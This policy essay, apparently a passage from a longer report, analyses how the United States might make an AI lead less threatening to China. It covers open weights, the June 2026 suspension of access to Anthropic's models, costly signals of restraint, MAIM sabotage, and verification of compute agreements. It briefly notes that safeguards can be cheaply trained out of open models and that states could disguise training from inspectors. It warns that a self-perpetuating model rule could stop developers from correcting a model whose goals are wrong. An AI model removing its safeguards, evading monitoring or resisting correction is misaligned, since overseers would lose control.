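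The table also shows a limit on open weights as a form of devaluation. Publication reduces W a great deal when a rival state has no other route to the capability, but it also gives that state something dangerous that it would otherwise lack. If the rival would soon have an equivalent model anyway, publication does little extra harm but also does little to reduce the rival's fear of falling behind.

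There is already evidence of the danger from criminals. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. AISI warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk of misuse, since users can remove its safeguards. It also notes that the lag of open models behind closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. A shorter lag reduces both W and this preparation time.

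Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an open Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The slow pace of repairs in 2026 supports Papadatos's view, at least for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws. Publishing weaker models, or publishing after a long delay, is less risky but also reduces the leader's advantage less.

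### Access that Washington switched off

A leader can avoid much of this risk by keeping a model on its own computers and letting others use it there. It can then watch for misuse and close accounts, but users have to trust that it won't close theirs without good reason. In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly users can lose access.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the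 order came from the Commerce Department.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the method revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts.

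American export controls had previously focused on chips and the machines that make them, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised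 to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it weakened the case for hosted access as a way to reassure other states. Washington acted without public warning, made no exception for allies and restored access for American organisations first. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 couldn't easily tell whether it had lost access because of a real danger, a misunderstanding or this domestic dispute.

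Officials who found a serious danger would still want this power, but they couldn't have used it against a model with public weights. Other kinds of sharing fall between these extremes.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient keeps after a break | What the leader can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the leader's computers | Work it has already done with the model | All further use, within hours |
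| Payments | Money it has already received | Later payments |
| A joint laboratory | Its researchers' knowledge, and any copies they made | Its own funding, chips and staff |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | The chips | Spare parts and replacements |
| Open weights | The model | Later versions |

A government could make its promise to share more credible by combining these forms, for example by publishing each model after a year and offering supervised use before then. If it later cut other states off, they would lose at most a year's progress.

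### Open models in Chinese and American policy

The American and Chinese governments have both promoted open models hoping to gain users and influence, and neither has offered them as a way to calm its rival. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American companies to publish open models, arguing that they had geostrategic value because they might become global standards. A month later, China's State Council promoted open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan and called for projects with international influence. The House Homeland Security Committee nevertheless treats China's use of the same policy as a threat, warning that Chinese models create dependence.

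American and Chinese companies publish some models and keep others closed. OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. They scored about 141 and 150 on Epoch AI's index. The Chinese company Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in the spring of 2026, only as a paid service. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to publish models, since a free download can win foreign users who wouldn't send their data to servers in China. If one of these companies took a clear lead, it would have more to lose by publishing, and its government might have more reason to stop it from doing so.

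American rules treat open and closed AI models differently. Export controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely download, but the Commerce Department could cut foreigners off from a closed model with safeguards. The Next Web reported that a new voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risks but so far leaves out open ones. One reason for caution may be that strict rules for American open models would leave the market to Chinese ones, which Washington can't regulate at the source.

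### The same model on different numbers of chips

Sharing a model equalises less than it seems to, because a model is useful only to someone who can run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That helps small businesses and universities, but a government that wants a million copies analysing satellite images or testing new drugs still needs data centres.

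If the United States gave China its best model but kept all its chips, it could still run 16 copies for every Chinese one. If each copy is worth the same, W is 15/16, or about 0.94, and sharing the model would achieve almost nothing. Each extra copy is probably less useful than the last, though. Gan assumes that quadrupling a laboratory's research computing power only doubles its speed, so 16 times as much would make it four times as fast, and W would be 0.75, which is still large. Goldstein and Salib are therefore right to include computing power in their agreement, even though this makes it much harder to get accepted.

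States also differ in how well they use the same technology. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many of them were as good or better. Germany concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions, gave them radios, and defeated France in six weeks. Two armies with identical AI models could be just as unequal if only one had trained its officers to use them, connected its sensors and kept its networks running under attack.

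Sharing a model would most help a state that has plenty of chips and skilled people but lacks the latest methods. China has the people, but American export controls limit its chips. Even if the United States published its best model, it could run many more copies than China could, and Chinese leaders would still have to worry about what it might do with them.

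## Promising not to exploit an AI lead

A state with more chips and better models can try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use them to threaten anyone's survival. Patell and Guest give the fullest account of how the United States might make that promise believable. They call the worst case "trampling", in which a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to destroy or subjugate another country. They define restraint as a government's decision not to trample even when AI would make it easy.

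A promise not to exploit an AI lead reduces what a rival fears it would lose by coming second, but the leader could still do just as much with its lead unless it also gave up an option that it couldn't easily get back. If China came to believe such a promise from the United States, coming second would look less dangerous, so the winner's advantage, W, would seem smaller to China even though American power hadn't changed. The promise is also narrow, because the United States could keep it and still outgrow China, win trade disputes or dominate the market for AI.

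The main aim of such a promise is to avoid a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Patell and Guest reject the objection that restraint is a favour to adversaries, because such a war would be very damaging for the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war.

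The promise would have to come from the government, although companies build the models. The Pentagon already buys from them, and in July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### Four ways to put a price on a promise

Patell and Guest use four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Kai Quek distinguished in 2021, and they test each one in a simple game in their appendices. In a version of that game with invented numbers, the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and China knows it. China can attack first, in which case each side loses 20 points. If China waits and the United States tramples it, China loses 100. An aggressive American government gains 60 by trampling, while a restrained one gains nothing. If both sides leave each other alone, both score zero.

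China can't tell which kind of government it faces. It does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the government will exploit its AI lead is above 20 percent, which is China's loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited.

| Signal | Example with AI | When the United States pays | Cost that makes even an aggressive government hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Later, and only if it breaks the vow | 60 or more |
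| Sunk cost | Money spent on research into making models obey limits | Now, whatever it does later | No amount |
| Instalment cost | Yearly payments for a foreign monitoring office | Later, whatever it does | No amount |
| Reducible cost | Chips deposited abroad | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | 60 or more |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive government has more reason to pay them. A restrained government would pay up to 20 points to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 80 because it would also gain 60 later. China therefore can't tell which kind of government it faces from any sum that a restrained one is willing to pay. Spending may still help indirectly, since voters might be angrier about a broken promise that had already cost them money.

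Tying hands and reducible costs work better because the government loses something only if it tramples. If that loss is 60 or more, neither kind of government gains from trampling, so both make the promise and keep it. China is then safe without knowing which kind it faces.

For either signal to reveal a government's type, two more conditions must hold. The penalty must be at least 80, which is the gain from trampling plus the losses from war. An aggressive government must also lose at least 20 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects China to catch up and threaten it. It would then accept an immediate war rather than make the promise. Few governments would expose themselves in this way, so it is more sensible to aim for a penalty that binds both types than for a signal that tells them apart.

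### When the price stops binding

The hard part is making the penalty large enough. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A deposit of $100 billion is about a third of 1 percent of annual American output. If AI made the economy ten times bigger, the same deposit would be about a thirtieth of 1 percent.

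Audience costs have the same weakness. Governments usually punish one another for broken promises by refusing to trade or cooperate later, but a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could ignore that punishment. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, because ruling as a hated tyrant is worse than leading a prosperous world that accepts its leadership, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

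The type-shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. China might believe a president who promises restraint but still be unsure whether the next one would keep the promise. The same president might become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of moderation in ordinary politics is weak evidence of how anyone would use such power.

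In the game, China should attack if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is above 20 percent. Suppose each American election has a 10 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, and that such a government stays in power. The chance that an aggressive government is in power is then 10 percent after one election, 19 percent after two and 27 percent after three. The promise might therefore be enough to prevent an attack if China expected to catch up with the United States before the third election.

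This calculation assumes that an aggressive government would use its advantage. If the penalty for breaking the promise were larger than the gain from trampling, a change of leader would matter much less, because the new president would face the same penalty. Such a penalty would therefore largely solve both problems, unless later leaders valued dominance even more or found a way to cancel the penalty.

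### What Washington could do now

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to make, but officials who repeat the same aims for years give a rival some evidence that they mean them. Regular talks also let the United States find out whether China believes American promises, and repeat those promises after each change of government. American diplomats could stress uses of AI that benefit both countries, such as research on diseases.

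So far the American message is mixed. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy described a peace on terms favourable to Americans that China could also "accept and live under". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, dismissed the claim as lacking substance. In January, according to Quaranto, Hegseth had announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Company leaders can undermine reassurance too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

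Developers could also write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A model trained on such a rule would decline to help plan the conquest of another country. But anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply train the refusals away, so the rule could stop ordinary customers but would hardly constrain the Pentagon. A company that writes such a rule may also clash with the government, as Anthropic did over its limits on military use.

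The rule would also need a definition of sovereignty both sides could accept. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and in the Shanghai Communiqué the United States acknowledged that claim without endorsing it. A model that helped plan Taiwan's defence would violate Chinese sovereignty in Beijing's view but not in Washington's.

Hardware could enforce some limits. Engineers have proposed chips that block certain uses, but the technology may be several years away. Deciding what to block would also be hard, because a model that is never used for weapons research might still discover a new material or a better sensor that the armed forces could use in weapons.

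A president could give senior defence posts to people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, although foreign governments may know little about most of them, and the next president could replace them. The government could also limit who can use models that lack the usual restrictions, audit each removal of a restriction and publish its procedure for changing the rules. With these measures in place, any plan to use AI against a rival would take longer, and more people would know about it.

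AI-designed weapons would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's procedures for its most secret projects. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting on such a project and inform only a handful of members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending these waivers for AI-designed weapons and declaring that the United States would use the weapons only in response to aggression. They admit the announcement could backfire, because a rival might conclude that the weapons were nearly ready.

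The last set of measures would give Congress more control over a first strike, whether nuclear or not. The Constitution requires Congress's approval for a formal war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks on their own authority. They must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days if it doesn't approve. Government lawyers have interpreted these requirements narrowly, arguing that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were too small to count as war.

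A new law would need careful drafting to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no troops and end within hours. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week, so it might not have covered such attacks.

Covert operations are another gap. A president can tell only eight senior members of Congress about one in "extraordinary circumstances". A president who gives no advance notice must inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", but the law sets no deadline. If Congress set one, breaking the promise would be politically riskier at home because opponents would hear of the plan earlier. Congress would still have to object to an attack that might look like a triumph.

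Patell and Guest don't think any of these measures would be enough alone, though several together might be. But the government that made the promise, or its successor, could reverse most of them, and adding more measures wouldn't fix that. An obedient Congress could repeal the laws, and a president could replace the staff and rewrite the internal rules in a few weeks.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

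Three more speculative ideas would take some of the decision out of American hands.

In an escrow arrangement, which is the reducible cost in the game, a third party would hold something valuable from the United States and keep or destroy it if the United States broke its word. A deposit returned on a fixed date would only delay an attack until the day after. Computer chips avoid this problem because the United States could leave them in a foreign country indefinitely and use them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States tried to exploit its AI lead.

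The deposit would have to be enormous, because the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China and could lose half its chips and still have about eight times as much. It might also capture the deposited chips as part of the same attack. The host could guard against this by destroying them at the first sign of trouble, so that the United States would have to strike two places at once.

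Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that can be used only for defence. One version would fire only after detecting an enemy attack. A simpler version uses geofencing, which disables a weapon if it crosses a set boundary. States already put technical locks on nuclear weapons to stop anyone from firing them without authorisation, but these locks don't stop the government itself from firing them.

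Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and the United States had no secret stock of ordinary weapons. They would also have to resist deception, since an American commander might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Geofencing is harder to fool because it depends only on the weapon's location. But a missile that switched off at the Chinese border would be useless for retaliation, so geofencing suits interceptors better than nuclear missiles.

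Automatic degradation would punish the United States by damaging its own assets. A device might cut the power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The nearest legal precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any member of the deal could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even a penalty that needs no further vote can fail if the states that must enforce it disagree about whether it applies.

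An automatic device would avoid that argument but create a worse danger, because a rival that forged convincing evidence of an American attack could shut down American data centres without using force. Patell and Guest add that a crude, manual version of the kill switch may already exist. In 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept hidden access to important American infrastructure.

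AI systems can also help design their successors, so a guarantee about today's model is worth little if that model can help build one without the same limits. The guarantee might have to require each system to refuse to work on any successor that lacks it. Nobody knows how to make such a rule last over many generations of models. A rule that did last would also be dangerous, because developers could no longer correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong.

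Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these ideas today, and say it is far from obvious that it should. They present the ideas as a last resort for when war seems close.

### How uncertainty helps

They conclude that the difficulty of reassuring a rival depends on what the rival believes. If China were sure both that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that Washington wanted to use it, reassurance would take great political effort and probably technical breakthroughs. If China doubted either point, a much weaker promise could be enough.

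In the game, China's estimated chance of being trampled is the product of three estimated probabilities: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use the advantage. With the invented figures from earlier, China attacks if the product is above 20 percent.

| China's beliefs | Advantage is possible | The United States gets it | It would use it | Chance of being trampled |
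|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of an American advantage | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| The same, after some reassurance | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Unsure about the technology | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| The same, after some reassurance | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |

The same modest reassurance prevents an attack only while China is unsure about American technology, and that doubt could disappear quickly. A breakthrough that raised the first two estimates to 80 percent would put the final figure at about 38 percent, well above the threshold, even if the United States had kept every promise. The promise is therefore most useful years before a decisive advantage seems close, when the stronger measures would also still be negotiable.

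### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on threats rather than trust. In a later article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article doesn't consider whether a state could build that trust deliberately.

The alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state knows this, so it doesn't try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

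MAIM lowers the value of a bid by making it less likely to succeed, while leaving the prize unchanged. If a state expects its rivals to stop it 70 percent of the time, a bid for a prize worth 100 points is worth only 30, even before subtracting the losses from a ruined project. This would work without the United States making a promise that rivals have to believe. But the effect depends on how likely rivals are to stop the bid. If sabotage worked only 20 percent of the time, the bid would still be worth 80 points.

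The main critics are three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarised their case a year later in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could then block the attack.

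The objection about targets is strongest against bombing. Corrupting a training run needs far less force, and the weak security of AI companies would make it easier. But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, because a victim that mistakes it for an ordinary technical failure won't be deterred, and one that is told what the saboteur can do will fix the weakness that made it possible.

The uncertainty about when to strike seems the more serious problem. Each side would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Deterrence held during the Cold War because both sides could retaliate after an attack, so neither had a reason to strike first, whereas stability under MAIM would depend on being ready to strike first.

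A policy of sabotage also fits badly with a promise of restraint. For the threat to remain credible, each side has to leave its own data centres open to attack, and a government that has promised not to exploit an AI lead would find it hard to explain why it was preparing to attack foreign laboratories.

### Would anyone attack first?

Restraint and MAIM both assume that a state might go to war over a rival's AI. Katzke and Futerman explain why, starting from the claim by advocates of an AI race that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to fear for its survival and may choose a limited attack with cyber operations or conventional missiles, betting that the US wouldn't start a nuclear war over data centres.

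A leader could avoid an attack only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals didn't understand the stakes or thought they could still win. Rivals would think they could win only in a close race, which the leader might lose. Katzke and Futerman accept the race enthusiasts' assumptions to criticise them, so their argument is about what would follow from a decisive advantage, not how likely an attack is.

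Expert opinion on the likelihood varies widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. At the low end they put Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues, who wrote in the title of a 2025 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that AI "probably won't" cause the next big war. A separate working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, starts to set out the factors that would raise or lower the danger.

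The closest historical evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. States have held back against stronger opponents. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. In 1969, when China had a few bombs, Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike, but the Soviet Union didn't attack.

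Sabotage has been more common. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Neither government admitted responsibility. Judging by past cases, an open attack on American data centres is unlikely because the United States has nuclear weapons, and secret interference is much more plausible. But there are few such cases, and in none of them did a state believe that its rival was about to become unbeatable.

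The game leads to the same conclusion. If attacking the United States risked nuclear retaliation, China might expect to lose 90 points from an attack instead of 20. It would then attack only if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 90 percent. The game also assumes that an attack always stops the American project. If attacks worked only half the time and China still expected to lose 20 points from attacking, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40 percent.

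Misjudgement could still cause a war that was in neither side's interest. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would give governments a shared idea of the risks. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, answers that speed is the danger, since it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Openness without speed would address both worries, but a leader that fears being copied has little reason to be open.

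Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they do not expect a moment of sudden defeat. He published this in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Chinese views may have hardened since.

### Making an attack pointless

Karl Mueller's chapter in that collection describes three broad ways a state can prevent an attack on its AI projects: protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival. Restraint is a form of reassurance. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent to sabotage because the victim may never learn who did it.

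Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI research, and spread out and harden its data centres. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment that lets one state dominate, because discoveries need testing and factories take time to build. If AI soon does most AI research, the steps might come faster than he expects, at least in software.

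Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would have the United States build an AI industry that could survive an attack and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to keep the country safe whoever develops AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it. That protection would also give Washington less to fear from coming second.

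If China could no longer sabotage American data centres, it would lose one of its few ways to stop an American bid for dominance, and would depend more heavily on America's promise not to exploit its lead. Better protection would therefore need to come with reassurance. If Washington hardened its laboratories and offered nothing else, Beijing might see this as preparation for the bid it feared. The period during the work would also be dangerous, because China could still attack but would know that it soon couldn't.

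In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer wars and military commitments abroad and more investment at home. On their view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten the security of the United States itself, and American nuclear weapons make that unlikely. Washington could then rely less on trade restrictions and more on partnerships that give it access to chips and minerals.

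If American leaders adopted that view, they would have less reason to race, whether or not China believed any promise. China would still have reason to worry even if they showed restraint, because CSIS also expects AI to let the United States replace soldiers with drones and cut its defence budget without losing fighting power.

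## Checking a reduction and undoing it

If American leaders came to value an AI lead less, Chinese inspectors could not observe that change directly. They could see only its effects on what the United States buys, builds, trains its officers to do and runs on its computers, and each of these effects could have another cause. A government might cut military spending on AI because it no longer values a lead, because it is short of money, or because it has moved the work somewhere secret.

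### Traces of what a government values

This evidence is most useful when it is hard to fake and hard to explain otherwise. The table ranks five traces by that standard, from strongest to weakest.

| Trace | What it suggests | How a state could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed systems, and units trained to use them | What the armed forces expect to fight with | Only at great expense, apart from software settings, which nobody can see |
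| Purchases of chips, power and weapons | How much the state will pay | By buying through companies or other countries |
| Computing use | What the state wants from AI now | By doing the sensitive work at an undeclared site |
| Budgets | Broad priorities | By moving money into secret accounts |
| Doctrine and speeches | What officials want others to believe | By publishing a new document |

Computing use would be the first thing to check if inspectors could see all of it, but a state could show them a data centre doing medical research and design its weapons elsewhere.

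The ranking suits missiles better than frontier AI, because private companies own most of the chips. A company that doubles its computing power to serve customers leaves the same evidence as a government preparing to dominate its rivals. A rival would learn more from a change that hurts the government making it, such as disbanding an army unit it has just spent years training.

### When inspection is dangerous

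Closer inspection would settle some doubts, but states have refused it even when they had nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. More monitoring makes the second state more likely to catch the first cheating, but it also reveals other information that would help the second state in a war or an arms race.

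An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack. Suppose inspectors must see 60 percent of a state's military sites to deter cheating. If their government would be tempted to attack only after seeing 80 percent, any level between the two would work. If it would be tempted at 40 percent, no agreement is possible, however much money both sides would save. Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, because the state could open up until cheating had no chance of success.

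Iraq faced the problem after the 1991 Gulf War. To prove it had given up its banned weapons, it would have had to let inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

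Coe and Vaynman wrote about conventional arms and weapons of mass destruction, but two of their examples from the 1920s and 1930s fit data centres well. The naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could count ships that took years to build in open yards. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but it can switch from medical research to weapons design within minutes without changing anything outside the building.

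To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors would have to get close to the model's parameters, the training methods and the customers' data, which the owner most wants to protect. A leader could give away its lead, and a laggard might reveal how weak it was, as Britain feared. Both would also show a possible saboteur where their power and cooling equipment stood. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres.

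Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party or better sensors could ease the problem. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to inspect a missile factory for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Much of the technical work on AI verification is a search for a similar method.

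### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. The table groups these methods and adds one for research limits.

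| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and models a chip has run | Older chips, and flaws that an untrusted manufacturer planted |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Chips without a tap |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the owner has declared | Work disguised to look like something else |
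| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, purchases and hiring | Small clusters of chips |
| Automated review of training code | New methods in use at monitored sites | Methods in use only at hidden sites |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon. The technical methods need much more work, and until that is done, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. Someone would still have to work out from the recording whether the cluster's use had broken a rule.

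Power readings have a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work when a cloud company cooperates, though less accurately when developers spread training across several providers. But nobody had systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Researchers have started to collect data for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current that chips draw, including some where training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

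Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. It cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new techniques in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips, too few for anyone to detect reliably. But many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one, so developers working in secret would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors could keep them off known clusters by reviewing all training there, which would leave hidden data centres as the main danger. If AI systems took over most research, a secret project would also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

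All these methods check a proxy for what governments fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large training runs because nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write a rule against dangerous development. Devaluation usually does not restrict training, so many of the checks would detect activity that the agreement allowed.

Some verification methods could still help. Baker and colleagues say theirs might cover rules on military limits and benefit-sharing, since the basic task is to establish which models, data and code an owner used. A leader that had promised to share its best model could use training records to show that its known data centres had produced nothing better. It would struggle to prove that it had never used the model to hunt for submarines, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According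 to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

A legal right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, which cannot refuse them. Scher notes that nobody has yet exercised this right.

### How different steps come undone

Even a perfect inspection only shows that a state is complying at the time. How long this reassures a rival depends on how quickly the state could undo the reduction and whether anyone would notice.

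| What the state would undo | Time needed | What a rival would see |
|---|---|---|
| Words, such as a pledge | Hours | An open withdrawal, but perhaps not a secret breach |
| Institutions, such as laws and oversight bodies | Weeks to years | Votes and published rules, but few internal orders |
| Hardware limits | Minutes to reconnect a chip, years to rebuild a factory | Construction and new power lines, but not a changed setting |
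| Published knowledge, including open weights | It cannot be done | Nothing, since the copies stay in circulation |

A country can often leave an agreement faster than it can regain the capability it gave up, as with the ABM Treaty and missile defence. Secrecy can matter more than the speed of reversal. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its germ-weapons programme for 17 years after signing the ban. Whether shared AI can be withdrawn depends on how it is shared, because Washington could suspend access to Anthropic's models but not to open weights.

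Barnett rates how hard it would be to recover from various setbacks to AI restraint. Governments could reverse a refusal to accept inspectors, and could track down chips that had spread too widely, though with difficulty. He thinks it would be almost impossible to undo advances in training methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

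A state can show inspectors that a weapons plant is empty, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has deleted a model. If one side broke a limit on training and later agreed to comply, the two governments could sign the same agreement again, but they could not verify that the model trained in violation was gone. The simplest hardware limit, switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors look, would be easy to verify, but it would end all civilian use of those chips, which devaluation is meant to preserve.

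### An agreement with a clock

A breakout is a state's secret or sudden return to what it had agreed to limit. The response window is the time in which its rival can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how this window shrinks during a 36-month pause in frontier AI. During the pause, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research.

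Gan first estimates how long the follower would need to catch up if it broke out while the leader stayed paused. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying supplies 81 percent of its progress at first but slows as less remains to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

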